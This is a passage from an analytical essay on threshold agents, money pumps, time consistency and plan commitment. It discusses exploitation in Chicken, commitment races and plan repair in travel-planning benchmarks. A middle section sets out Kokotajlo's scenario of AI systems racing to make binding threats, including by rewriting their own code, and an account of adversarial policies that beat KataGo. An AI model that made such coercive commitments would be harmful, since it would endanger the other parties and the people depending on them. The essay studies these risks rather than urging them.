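That seems to favour ignoring past gains, but an agent that does so presumably ignores past payments too, which exposes it to a much worse trick. The outsider charges 2, cancels the collection and presents the same list again. Looking only ahead, the agent sees an option worth 12 − 2 = 10 at the top, so it pays again. It can go on paying indefinitely, although the free option is on the list every time. These repeated payments make this a money pump in the strict sense, unlike the single fee in the original coin example.

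An agent that counts its payments stops after the first fee, because a second would reduce its total to 8. It moves down the list instead and collects the 12 for free. With a carried-forward threshold of 0, it stops once it has paid 12 in all. Counting the total therefore seems the better policy, even though it lets an outsider profit from money that somebody else paid the agent. The outsider gains nothing extra by paying the 6 herself, since she could then charge 8 instead of 2 but would still be only 2 ahead.

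However, counting the past is not enough to keep an agent consistent. *Time-Consistency of Optimization Problems* (Osogami and Morimura, 2012) describes a traveller who wants the shortest average journey but also to avoid very long delays. The traveller measures the risk of such delays with a formula that gives extra weight to long journeys, and limits the result to 130 minutes. Traffic is normal with probability 0.8 and busy otherwise.

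The traveller can drive through town B, which takes 60 minutes in total if traffic is normal and 120 if it is busy. The traveller can instead drive first to town B′, find out about the traffic there, and then either continue directly or make a detour through B. The best plan is to go to B′, make the detour if traffic is normal and continue directly if it is busy. This plan takes 71.2 minutes on average and has a risk of 127.8, which is within the limit.

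But if the traveller reaches B′, finds the traffic busy and applies the limit again, the direct road has a risk of 143.9, even counting the time already spent driving. So the traveller has to make the detour. Someone who re-plans like this makes the detour whatever the traffic, and the journey always takes five minutes longer than driving through B. The new calculation leaves out the good results possible in normal traffic, which had made the original plan acceptable.

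### Sharing the slack between branches

The formula for a carried-forward threshold counts the good results on other branches as if those branches would have gone to plan. They might not have if the outsider was ready to interfere whichever way the coin landed.

Suppose she would also have removed the 20 after heads. The agent would then have used the 8 it expected on tails to calculate its threshold for heads: (10 − ½ × 8)/½ = 12. Its threshold on tails is still 0. If she holds it to the minimum on both branches, it gets 12 on heads and nothing on tails, an average of 6. It meets its carried-forward threshold on each branch but misses its overall threshold of 10 by 4, because both branches use the same slack.

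To prevent this, the agent has to divide the slack before it learns which branch it is in. It could require 20 on heads and 0 on tails, or 12 and 8, or any other pair that averages 10. It could not require 12 on heads and 0 on tails, because that pair averages only 6.

Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022), in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, give a general method for doing this. They add the level of the constraint to the description of the agent's situation, alongside facts such as how much money it has. At each step the level may rise on some branches and fall on others, as long as the changes average to zero. A plan that depends on both the situation and the current level then stays optimal at every later point.

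Carpentier and colleagues give the example of a dam whose manager sells electricity over twelve periods and wants a probability of at least 0.9 that the reservoir will be at least half full at the end. After a dry period, the manager can accept a lower probability, provided that a higher one after wet periods makes up for it. They show that putting a fixed price on missing the target and letting the manager weigh it against revenue would be simpler but does not guarantee consistency, because the price that enforces the target at the start is usually wrong later.

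The method requires the manager to know all the possible amounts of inflow and their probabilities. If the dam cracks and the manager had never considered that it might, the plan has no level for that case. The manager can't add a level afterwards without taking slack from the other branches, and by then those branches are no longer possible.

Chow and Pavone divide the slack by allowing every branch to do worse than planned by the same amount. In the coin example, the plan is worth 14, which is 4 more than required, so the threshold would be 16 on heads and 4 on tails. The outsider could still charge 8 for the 12 after tails, but she could no longer bring the average below 10 by interfering on both branches.

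This rule also limits how much slack an unlikely branch can receive. If the lottery player plans to save either way, the limit on the risk of bankruptcy after a win is 0.165, whereas the carried-forward formula would allow 1.2. But the protection depends on the plan. If the player had planned to squander the winnings, the limit after a win would be 1.02, which would still allow squandering.

### Plans that begin with a lottery

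Some plans meet a limit on average by choosing at random between two courses of action. An agent with such a plan has to remember the result of the draw as well as its target. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a system can wait or try to reach a goal. Nine attempts in ten change nothing, and the rest end in success or permanent failure.

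Suppose one in ten of those decisive attempts ends in failure, and the designer wants the overall probability of failure to be no more than 0.09. If the system makes an attempt with the same positive probability at every step, however small, it will eventually succeed or fail, and its probability of failing is 0.1. The only constant probability that meets the limit is therefore zero, which means never trying. The system does much better if it randomizes once, so that with probability 0.9 it keeps trying until it succeeds or fails, and otherwise it never tries. It then fails with probability 0.09 and succeeds with probability 0.81.

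Omidi and colleagues do not consider plans that break, but suppose that in their example an interruption makes the system plan again after it has drawn the instruction to wait. A new draw gives it another 0.9 chance of trying, which raises the overall probability of failure to 0.099. Each draw looks acceptable by itself, but together they exceed the limit. Someone who wants the system to try only has to interrupt it whenever it draws the instruction to wait.

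### Whether an indifferent agent has lost anything

One might object that none of this counts as exploitation, because a threshold agent does not care about anything above its threshold. In a classic money pump, the victim wants the money. Osogami and Morimura quote an example from George Ainslie in which Ms Hyperbolic sells her winter coat cheaply every spring and buys it back at a high price every autumn, though she would rather have kept the difference. An agent that pays 2 for the 12 and ends up with 10 considers averages of 15 and 16 equally acceptable, so it would not have paid anything in advance to prevent the fee.

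I think this objection is right about the single fee.

It holds even for the fee of 12 under a carried-forward threshold, since the plan still averages 10. It fails when the agent misses its own threshold. An agent averages 6 if the outsider interferes on both branches, and one that keeps paying to collect the same prize can end up with a net loss. The traveller also does worse by their own standard, because they wanted a shorter journey and took one that was certain to be longer.

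The designer may have lost something even when the agent has not, if the designer values every unit and chose a threshold only to keep the agent from pursuing its goal too aggressively. That designer loses 6 on average when the agent gives away the 12 out of indifference. A designer who has no use for anything above the threshold loses nothing. Whether the agent has been exploited therefore depends partly on why it has a threshold.

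### Repairs and what they give up

The simplest fix is a tie-break that favours the acceptable option with the highest expected value. The agent would then collect the 12 for free whether its threshold was fresh or carried forward, and wherever the free option appeared on the list. But it would also maximise expected value whenever it could reach its threshold, which is what Armstrong and the SatisfIA designers wanted to avoid.

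Jaffray's dominance rule gives up less, because it excludes only dominated options. It still stops the agent from paying for something it can have for free, but it does not help if the better option is risky. Suppose the outsider offers a sure 2 or an even chance of 0 or 30. The gamble is worth 15, but it does not dominate the 2, so an agent with a carried-forward threshold of 0 may still take the 2.

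Haviv preferred to apply the limit to each possible course of events instead of to their average. This solves "squander or save", because a winner who squandered the money would exceed the limit of 0.3. In the coin example, a floor of 10 on each branch would rule out registering the 8, so the agent would register the 12 from the start.

Osogami and Morimura prove that a limit guarantees consistency for every objective only if a plan that satisfies it now is certain to satisfy it later. A floor under the worst possible result meets this condition, but a floor under the expected value does not, because the expected value can fall as the agent learns more. Applying the limit at every point rules out the traveller's best plan and leaves the drive through B, which takes 72 minutes on average instead of 71.2.

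The loss can be much greater than 0.8 minutes. In Haviv's example, no plan satisfies the stricter limit, because half the time chance leads to the region where 0.2 of the time is spent in bad states. A threshold agent that required every result to be at least 10 would no longer judge gambles by their expected value. It would have to reject an even chance of 0 or 20, which the original rule accepts.

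Chong and colleagues suggest applying limits only to what the decision maker can control. In Haviv's example, that means ignoring the poor region and applying the limit of 0.125 to the two regions that follow y. The decision maker then chooses b whether planning from x or from y. But the process spends 0.15 of its time in bad states on average, so the plan is consistent only because it no longer meets the original limit. Sally, with her threshold of 9 paperclips, would have the same problem. She would ignore the branch that yields 8, which she can't control, and accept the 9 on the other.

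Unlike a carried-forward threshold, a floor needs no probability, so "at least 10" still has a definite meaning after an unforeseen event, such as the operator calling off the toss. But the floor then works exactly like a fresh threshold, so the outsider can still charge 2 for the 12 unless the agent also has a tie-break.

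## Whether others profit more from a rigid agent or an open one

The outsider in the coin example profits by making the agent choose again, so agents that rarely reopen their plans seem to have an advantage. But an opponent can also profit from knowing that an agent won't change its mind. Both dangers appear in the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or drive straight.

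### A predictor who moves first

Macé and colleagues use a version of Chicken in which a driver called Alice faces an opponent who can predict her perfectly. She sees his move before making her own. She gets 0 if he swerves and she drives on, −1 if he drives on and she swerves, and −10 if they crash.

If Alice decides only when she sees his move, she will swerve whenever he drives on, because swerving gets her −1 and crashing gets her −10. He foresees this and drives on. If her policy is never to swerve, he foresees that too and swerves to avoid the crash, so she gets 0. She does better with this policy because it commits her to crashing if he drives on, which she expects never to have to do.

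Some predictors may drive on whatever Alice's policy is. Macé and colleagues call this the crazy type, though it includes drivers who have just predicted her wrongly. Let *p* be the probability she should have assigned to this type before the game. Never swerving gets her 0 against a normal predictor and −10 against the crazy type, an average of −10*p*. Swerving whenever the predictor drives on gets her −1 against both types, so it is the better policy if *p* is above 1/10.

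Suppose Alice has never thought of the crazy type. She adopts the policy of never swerving and expects the predictor to give way, but he drives on. Only then does it occur to her that he might drive on whatever her policy is.

A closed-minded Alice ignores the discovery and drives on. If the other driver is the crazy type, they crash. Her plan covered this situation, but she wrote the instruction to drive on to deter him, and the crazy type doesn't respond to deterrence.

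An open-minded Alice asks which policy she should have chosen had she known of both types. If she now puts *p* above 1/10, she swerves and loses only 1. But a normal predictor can foresee this too, so he drives on to make her think of the crazy type. Alice then swerves, even though he would otherwise have swerved himself.

| Alice | Against a normal predictor | Against the crazy type | Average if *p* is 0.3 |
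|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | 0 | −10 | −3 |
| Open-minded, with *p* set at 0.3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The open-minded Alice is still harder to exploit than a driver who decides on the spot. If she sets *p* at 0.05, she drives on even after the discovery. A normal predictor foresees that and swerves, so he gains nothing by trying to make her aware of the new possibility. How easily others can exploit her depends on how much weight she gives to a possibility that an opponent has just brought to her attention.

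Macé and colleagues assume that Alice picks the best policy. A threshold agent might instead accept any policy that averages at least −2. Before the discovery, both policies pass, so it may adopt the one that swerves, and a normal predictor can then profit without teaching it anything. If it adopts the policy of never swerving and breaks ties in favour of its plan, it keeps to that policy until *p* exceeds 0.2, whereas Alice gives way at 0.1. This makes it harder to exploit through new discoveries, but when *p* is between 0.1 and 0.2 it risks a crash that Alice would avoid. With a stricter threshold of −0.5, only never swerving passes at first, and neither policy passes once *p* exceeds 0.05, so the threshold rule gives the agent no basis for choosing between them.

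### Optimal or unexploitable

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable through awareness growth if two conditions hold for some kind of adversary. First, the adversary's best policy makes the agent aware of something new. Second, the policies the agent then considers best do worse against that adversary than the ones it considered best before, even when the agent judges both with its new awareness. The open-minded Alice meets both conditions when *p* is above 1/10, since her new policy yields −1 against a normal predictor and her old one yielded 0.

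An agent might also want its policy to be ex-ante optimal, meaning best by its revised prior. The example shows that an agent can't always find a policy that is both optimal in this sense and unexploitable. When *p* is above 1/10, the only optimal policy is to swerve when he drives on, and the only unexploitable one is never to swerve. When *p* is below 1/10, never swerving is both optimal and unexploitable. The two goals conflict when a discovery leads the agent to a policy that is better on average over all the opponents it might face, but worse against the opponent who arranged the discovery.

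For agents that care more about avoiding exploitation, Macé and colleagues define a variant that reopens its plan only when this would not make it exploitable. Otherwise, it accepts only policies that were acceptable before the discovery. In Chicken, this variant never swerves, so a normal predictor gives way to it. But the variant also crashes into the crazy type, as a closed-minded agent does, even though it now knows that this type exists.

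Macé and colleagues prefer the optimal version because they think the other one "unduly privileges avoiding exploitation." If Alice puts *p* at 0.3, she values never swerving at −3, when she could have had a policy worth −1. She becomes aware of the crazy type by meeting him, so she would be following a policy she considers mistaken in the case where the mistake harms her most.

Their preference is easier to accept when Alice is compared with a driver who knew about both types all along. If that driver put *p* above 1/10, she would also plan to swerve, and a normal predictor would exploit her too. Reopening the plan therefore leaves Alice no worse off than if she had known about both types from the start. One critic in the discussion of the post was not reassured by this, because someone who gives in to threats is exploitable in the ordinary sense even if giving in was the best policy from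 the start.

Another critic pointed out that the actual mix of opponents may differ from the one Alice imagines. If one predictor in fifty is the crazy type, never swerving averages −0.2, while an open-minded Alice who sets *p* at 0.3 averages −1. If one in five is crazy, never swerving averages −2, and the open-minded Alice still averages −1. This seems the more serious difficulty for the open-minded agent, because normal predictors benefit when she overestimates how common the crazy type is, and they supply some of the experience she bases her estimate on.

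Opponents can also outlast an agent whose commitments expire. Eventual Learning, a rule from *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, updates the agent's prior after a delay. Suppose Alice follows this rule with a delay of 20 weeks and plays Chicken every week. She knows about both types of opponent but thinks the crazy one unlikely, so at first she never swerves. An opponent who drives on every week will crash into her for about 20 weeks, after which her prior includes his stubbornness and she begins to swerve. If his payoffs mirror hers, he loses 180 more in those crashes than he would have by swerving and then gains 1 a week, so he needs about 180 further weeks to break even. With a delay of one week, he would need only nine. A longer delay makes the agent harder to wear down, but it also means more crashes when the opponent really is the crazy type.

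### Racing to commit

Alice's original policy works because the predictor responds to it. Among agents that respond to one another's commitments, each has a reason to commit before the others do. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this incentive can lead them to commit too early, with disastrous results.

He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to a credible threat unless it has a reputation to protect. An agent that commits first can therefore largely control one that commits later, just as the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins a game of Chicken.

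Whether an agent commits "first" here depends on what it has learned about the others by then, not on clock time. If it studies an opponent beforehand, it may discover that the opponent has already committed, and its best response will then be to give way. It can avoid that by committing before it looks. But the less it has looked and thought, the fewer possibilities it will have considered, so a race to commit first tends to produce plans that later run into something unforeseen. Kokotajlo's post compares becoming updateless to making a whole set of commitments at once, which carries the same risk on a larger scale.

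All the agents would benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing early. Two agents can also commit without knowing that the other is doing the same, like drivers in a game of chicken who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. Neither can then give way, even though both would now like to.

This can happen even if both agents intend only to resist bullying. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share. One defines fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which makes each side's gain proportional to the most it could have gained.

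The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can clash. Suppose the systems have 100 units to divide and the second can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives 50 to each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first system about 67 and the second about 33, because the first can use twice as much. If the first system is committed to Kalai–Smorodinsky and the second to Nash, their demands add up to about 117, and each is committed to retaliating against the other because it sees the other as a bully.

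Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit early prevents even sensible agents from thinking long enough to foresee this and choose better commitments. To the objection that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people, he replies that an AI system could bind itself far more firmly by changing its own code, and might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets. Her threat was harmless because she couldn't have carried it out. He does not claim that disastrous commitments are likely, and says he is not certain the problem is a big one.

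The collision already appears in a much older exchange about the assumptions of game theory. In *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, Gibbard (1992) commented on a paper by McClennen, and both philosophers rejected choosing in a simultaneous game as though one were moving first. A driver who reasons this way assumes that the other driver will have foreseen whatever she does and responded to it, so driving on looks best. If both drivers reason this way, they crash head-on and die.

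Gibbard attributes the mistake to confusing two readings of the same thought. A driver may reasonably believe "if I am going to drive on, he expects me to", because she thinks she and the other driver will both work out what is rational. It doesn't follow that if she *were* to drive on, he would have expected it and swerved. Gibbard compares her to someone who is good at arithmetic and has won prizes of $58 and $67, which she can collect only by writing down the correct total. She can be confident that if she is going to write $130, the total is $130. But that gives her no reason to write $130, because writing it won't change the total.

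Macé and colleagues' Alice does not make this mistake, because her predictor does respond to whatever policy she adopts. Her advantage depends on that arrangement being one-sided. If her opponent is also trying to commit without regard to her, she can no longer be sure that never swerving will make him swerve.

### Attempts to stop the race

One reply to Kokotajlo is that commitment races trap only agents that give in too readily. Suppose two players have $10 to divide, and one regards $5 each as fair. The other demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing if refused. The first player can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 on average, so he would have done better to ask for half. Likewise, the first player would accept a demand for $9 with a probability slightly below 5/9. Because demanding more than half always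 lowers the other player's average gain, he has no reason to commit to such a demand early.

This defence would be especially useful to a threshold agent. An opponent who knows that the agent accepts any sure amount of at least $3 will demand $7 and leave it $3. Refusing such demands at random removes the opponent's incentive to make them, but the agent needs resolve to follow through. Once the opponent has demanded $7, accepting with a probability of about 5/7 yields an average of $2.14, which is below the agent's threshold, while accepting for certain yields an acceptable $3. Before the demand, however, the plan to refuse at random yields $5 if the opponent would respond to it by asking for half.

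In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) doubts that such policies solve the general problem. They work if everyone adopts them, or if the other side chooses its demand in response. But an agent that refuses to adapt its policy to the other side, for fear of losing bargaining power, should expect some opponents to refuse for the same reason. An opponent who has already committed to $7 will still demand it, and the players will often end up with nothing.

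The same objection applies to the hope that updatelessness will end the race. Updatelessness may save an agent from commitments that are foolish only because the agent overlooked something, but the agent still has an incentive to keep its decision independent of the other side's. If two updateless agents both do this, they are in effect playing simultaneous Chicken, and each may drive on if it thinks the other is likely enough to swerve.

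DiGiovanni also examines a bargaining procedure proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Each side begins with the outcome it considers fair. If they disagree, each makes a series of offers that are worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side, until their offers meet. Both do worse than if they had agreed immediately, but they avoid a fight, and neither gains by starting with a more selfish idea of fairness.

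Getting both sides to take part is difficult. An agent that is confident its opponent will back down may prefer to stay out, because agreeing to the procedure would make a fight less dangerous and encourage the opponent to demand more. The opponent could promise not to demand more, but to check that promise, the agent would need to know what the opponent would have demanded if it had believed there would be no procedure. This makes the promise much harder to verify than an ordinary one about future conduct.

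Another proposal is to require a delay before any commitment becomes binding, so that agents can see one another's commitments and withdraw their own. This directly addresses the case of two drivers who throw out their steering wheels at the same time. But it can also start a new race over what to do during the delay, and opponents have a reason to put pressure on an agent known to withdraw under it.

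More recent work has not settled the matter. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that a superintelligent system could resist an opponent's influence by not simulating that opponent until it had made its own commitment. A correction added within days reports a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. The revised, narrower claim is that if both sides race and their demands overlap slightly, the method could keep the overlap from escalating into disaster.

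DiGiovanni expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. More kinds of agents will accept fair demands, so an agent that expects to meet many others has a reason to prefer them. But he disputes that intelligence alone guarantees that agents will avoid such conflict. That seems right, because the mistakes in a commitment race come from what an agent chooses not to find out, and greater intelligence does not by itself remove its reason for staying ignorant.

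### Opponents who gain only when the agent loses

In Chicken, an opponent who knows that Alice will drive on has a reason to give way, because he wants to avoid the crash too. When the two sides' interests are wholly opposed, an opponent has no such reason, and anything he knows about a fixed policy helps him find the situation in which it does worst.

The operator may not even need to predict anything. Suppose that in the coin example he pays the prizes himself and can secretly decide how the coin lands. The resolute agent has registered to take 8 on tails, a plan it values at 14 because heads would pay 20. The operator makes the coin land tails and pays out 8. An agent that reopened its plan on discovering the trick could still pay to switch and end up with 10.

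If an opponent can choose the branch, a plan is worth only what it yields on its worst one. The threshold rule makes no allowance for this, so a plan that yields 30 on heads and nothing on tails passes easily with an average of 15. The danger is that the agent mistakes the operator's choice for chance. If it knows beforehand that the operator can choose, it should expect nothing from this plan and reject it.

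In some games, an agent can protect itself without reopening its plan if the plan is to be unpredictable. Gibbard describes *ampeh*, a game played by girls in Ghana in which both players jump and land on one foot. One tries to land on the same foot as the other, and the other tries not to match. He imagines two robots that can read each other's programs. They cannot both predict each other in time, because then one would ensure a match and the other would prevent it. If only one can predict the other, it wins every round. But a robot that chose its foot by a truly random process would lose only half the time, even if its opponent had read its entire program.

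In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs specifically to defeat KataGo, then among the strongest programs for the board game Go, while KataGo's policy stayed fixed. Their programs won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

Adversaries trained against KataGo won by leading it into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. A policy that beats the best human players can therefore still contain responses that lose the game, and an opponent who trains against it can learn to provoke them. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, so an attacker may not need access to the particular program it wants to beat. Human experts could learn the method and win consistently without a computer's help.

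Wang and colleagues also tested the obvious defence of training KataGo against the attack, but the underlying weakness persisted. This counts against the idea that designers can make a fixed policy safe by revising it after a known exploit, since the revised policy is also fixed and an opponent can study it in turn. The result concerns Go programs of that period and does not establish how well later defences work.

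The experiments test fixed policies, not resolute choice, because KataGo has no earlier plan to follow when its present judgment disagrees. It evaluates each position as it arises and blunders because it evaluates some of them badly. An agent with the same flaw would make the same blunders however willing it was to reconsider, because it would not notice that anything had gone wrong.

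## What a fixed plan costs when the world changes

A committed agent can lose value even when nobody is trying to exploit it, because the world may change after it makes its plan. Its *rigidity cost* is the value it loses by following its plan when a revised one would have done better. In the coin example, the resolute agent takes the 8 after tails when it could have paid 2 for the 12 and netted 10, so its rigidity cost is 2.

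Revising a plan has drawbacks too. It takes time, during which the world may change again, and it can upset people who were counting on the old plan. AI researchers have compared these drawbacks with those of keeping a plan since the early 1990s, first in simulated grid worlds and more recently with language-model agents. The agents they studied try to score as many points as possible or to reach a stated goal. None is a threshold agent, so what follows about threshold agents extends that work.

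### Bold and cautious agents

Kinny and Georgeff (1991) ran the first controlled test in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulation in which an agent moves around a grid, avoiding obstacles and scoring points by filling holes that appear and disappear while it plans and moves. They measured an agent's effectiveness as its score divided by the highest score it could have achieved.

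The experiments varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, how long planning took (4, 2 or 1 units of time), and how often the agent re-planned. A cautious agent re-planned after every step, a less cautious one after four steps, and a bold one only when it reached the end of its plan.

Some simple arithmetic shows why planning time matters. Suppose a hole is eight steps away and each step takes one unit of time.

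| Agent | Time to reach the hole if planning takes 4 | If planning takes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Re-plans after every step | 40 | 16 |
| Re-plans after four steps | 16 | 10 |
| Re-plans only at the end | 12 | 9 |

Bold agents did better than cautious ones when planning was slow, but they lost their lead in fast-changing worlds where planning was quick. There, being cautious took little time, and a bold agent would often keep heading for a hole that had already disappeared.

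Kinny and Georgeff then tested a bold agent that also re-planned whenever its target vanished, and it beat the more cautious agents throughout. This suggests that much of the harm from the bold agent's rigidity came from failing to notice that its plan had become pointless. The improved agent still ignored most of what happened around it. Its behavior is close to McClennen's version of resolution, which binds an agent only while events unfold as it expected.

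A threshold agent might behave like this without being specially designed to. If it is heading for a hole that meets its threshold, it has no reason to change course for a better hole, but it does have a reason if its target disappears. The experiment shows that this can be a good policy even for an agent that wants as many points as possible. However, the designers knew that holes could vanish and told the agent to watch for it.

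### How much commitment pays

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the test in a richer version of Tileworld. The agent had to keep itself supplied with fuel, could stockpile tiles, and earned more for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape. It therefore had more to think about than in the original task, where every goal was of the same type. Its commitment came from the filter Pollack had designed with Bratman and Israel.

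Pollack compared 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before completing its plan, while the least committed one stopped to weigh every change it perceived. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate of change. Its advantage grew as the world changed faster, then shrank.

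Pollack attributes the peak to two opposing effects. In a faster world, the agent has more options and less time to consider them, so it benefits more from ignoring most of them. But it also completes a smaller share of its tasks, so each good opportunity it misses matters more.

The difference between the two agents was not statistically significant in the slowest world or the fastest. Scores in the slowest world varied widely because an agent could sometimes complete everything. Both agents did badly in the fastest world. Pollack also found that, past a certain point, making an agent more committed did not help it further, and making it less committed did not hurt it more.

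These results support commitment more strongly than Kinny and Georgeff's do, but the two studies don't necessarily conflict. Pollack varied only the degree of commitment and the rate of change, so her experiment does not show whether the bold agent would still have done better if planning had taken little time.

### Deciding when to think again

In these experiments, the designer fixed each agent's level of commitment in advance. That is a problem if the designer doesn't know how fast the agent's world will change. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), Schut and Wooldridge proposed letting the agent choose its level of commitment as it goes along.

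One approach adapts a framework by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald that treats deliberation as one more action the agent can take. Before each step, the agent decides whether to carry on or stop to think. It stops only if the expected improvement to its next action is greater than the loss from the delay.

Suppose an agent is heading for a hole worth 6 and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that looking around would reveal a hole worth 10 at the same distance. Deliberating would raise its score by 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 on average, so it should deliberate if the time this takes would lower its score by less than 0.8. Schut and Wooldridge report that agents using their method outperformed agents with fixed policies in Tileworld.

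The calculation requires probabilities for how the world will change. Schut and Wooldridge assume the agent knows these probabilities and that they stay the same, an assumption they acknowledge may be very demanding. Their agent can therefore adapt to an unfamiliar mix of events, but it can't estimate the value of thinking about a kind of event missing from its model.

A threshold agent would also reconsider less often than Schut and Wooldridge's. If its threshold is 5, the hole worth 6 is already acceptable and finding one worth 10 is no improvement. Reconsidering can help it only if the first hole might disappear or turn out to be worth less than 5. Most of the opportunities it missed would not count as losses by its own standard.

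### Repairing a plan or replacing it

An agent that revises its plan has to decide how much of it to change. Suppose an airline cancels a traveller's flight. The agent could use plan repair, finding another flight and moving only the appointments that the new arrival time makes impossible. Full re-planning means solving the whole problem again, which may change the hotel and the museum visits even if they were still fine.

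Planning researchers call the similarity between the old plan and its replacement *plan stability*. One way to measure the difference is to count the actions that appear in only one of the two plans. If the old plan was A, B, C, D and the new one is A, B, E, the difference is 3.

Fox, Gerevini, Long and Serina compared plan repair with re-planning in 2006. According to Tewari's *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026), repair changed 8.9 per cent of the original plan's first-step actions in one set of their tests, while re-planning changed 66.0 per cent. Repair's advantage grew with the size of the problem. Tewari adds that Nebel and Koehler had proved that reusing a plan is, in the worst case, no easier than planning from scratch.

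Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, tested the same choice on travel itineraries that became unworkable after the traveller had accepted them. They compared three programs:

- LLM-Z3 re-plans from scratch. A language model extracts the traveller's requirements, and a solver looks for a complete itinerary that meets them.
- IPyHOPPER repairs the plan without using a language model. It treats the trip as a hierarchy of tasks, replaces a task that contains the failed action, and moves up to a larger task if that doesn't work.
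- An adaptation of a system called iTIMO has a language model edit the itinerary directly by adding, replacing or deleting items.

The first test had 500 cases in which one flight, hotel or attraction became unavailable. In 125 of them, the traveller had insisted on a hotel that was no longer available, so the right answer was that no itinerary could meet the request. The second test had 200 solvable cases in which two or three things failed at once.

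| Program | Language model | Success, one failure | Success, several failures | Itinerary kept, one failure | Itinerary kept, several failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Z3 (re-planning) | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0% | 93.0% | 65.4% | 57.3% |
| LLM-Z3 (re-planning) | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.6% | 85.5% | 65.3% | 57.0% |
| LLM-Z3 (re-planning) | Qwen 3.8 Flash | 91.0% | 84.0% | 65.4% | 57.1% |
| IPyHOPPER (repair) | none | 96.8% | 89.0% | 92.7% | 86.7% |
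| iTIMO adapter (editing) | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.8% | 67.0% | 92.6% | 86.2% |
| iTIMO adapter (editing) | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6% | 75.5% | 92.3% | 86.7% |
| iTIMO adapter (editing) | Qwen 3.8 Flash | 67.0% | 67.0% | 92.0% | 86.4% |

No program did best on every measure. With one failure, LLM-Z3 using Gemini solved 485 cases and IPyHOPPER solved 484, but IPyHOPPER kept far more of the itinerary. With several failures, LLM-Z3 using Gemini succeeded most often. IPyHOPPER usually took about two seconds, but it reached the five-minute limit in 12 of the 200 harder cases. Direct editing changed little but used many times more text from the language model than re-planning did.

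The figures for how much of the itinerary survived cover only successful revisions, so part of the gap could have arisen because the programs solved different cases. Yuan and colleagues compared LLM-Z3 using Gemini with IPyHOPPER on the cases that both solved, and the gap remained. In the 346 such cases with one failure, re-planning made 6.8 changes on average and repair made one.

The comparison is still somewhat unfair to re-planning, because LLM-Z3 was not instructed to stay close to the old itinerary and accepted any itinerary that met the requirements. A threshold agent that re-plans from scratch is likewise indifferent between an acceptable plan that keeps the old hotel and one that changes it for no reason. Breaking ties in favour of the existing plan, which earlier helped to prevent needless switching after tails, would also prevent these unnecessary changes.

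### Language models and disrupted trips

The programs in Yuan and colleagues' study limited how much the language model had to do. In *TripTide*, Karmakar, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025) instead asked language models to write the whole revised itinerary for 1,000 trips of three, five or seven days. Each trip had one disruption, which could affect a single activity, a whole day or most of the trip.

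Each traveller also has an attitude to change. A "Flexi-Venturer" accepts new arrangements readily. A "Plan-Bound" traveller wants as little change as possible, so if one activity falls through, only that activity should change. The same revision can therefore be good for one traveller and bad for another.

The table shows how often each model produced a plan that met all the constraints, and how often it responded to the disruption with a meaningful change.

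| Model | Met all constraints: 3, 5 and 7 days | Responded: 3, 5 and 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4%, 42.0%, 32.5% | 89.5%, 81.8%, 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0%, 29.1%, 16.3% | 97.7%, 82.0%, 88.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 18.3%, 5.9%, 3.1% | 75.9%, 50.3%, 100% |

Karmakar and colleagues conclude that models handle disruptions less well as trips get longer, and they repeat this conclusion in the version published the following year (Karmakar, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026). In the 2025 figures, however, only GPT-4o's response rate falls steadily with trip length. Phi-4-mini responded to every disruption on the seven-day trips, but only about 3 per cent of its plans met all the constraints. How often a model changes its plan is evidently a poor guide to whether the new plan will work. These models are much older than those in Yuan and colleagues' study, so their success rates are weak evidence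 about current systems.

A local repair can leave a plan that looks complete but no longer works. Three experts reviewed 100 revised itineraries and found many sensible substitutions, but also changes that did not solve the problem. In one case, it would have been too dark to visit an underground garden at 6 p.m., so the model sent the traveller to a zoo at 7.30 p.m. In others, the model told the traveller to leave earlier but did not adjust the activities that depended on the departure time.

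Even a workable revision may not be one the traveller wants. *Trip+* (2026) tested 18 language models on planning trips minute by minute and revising them when circumstances changed. The models tended to produce technically feasible but exhausting itineraries that differed sharply from what the travellers preferred.

### Failures that nobody announces

In the travel tests, the agent learns what has gone wrong. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also tests what happens when the agent has to find out for itself. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, gives language-model agents tasks that require several software tools in sequence, such as looking up a share price and converting it into euros. The researchers wrote 400 tasks and ran each one normally and with each of four kinds of failure, making 2,000 cases.

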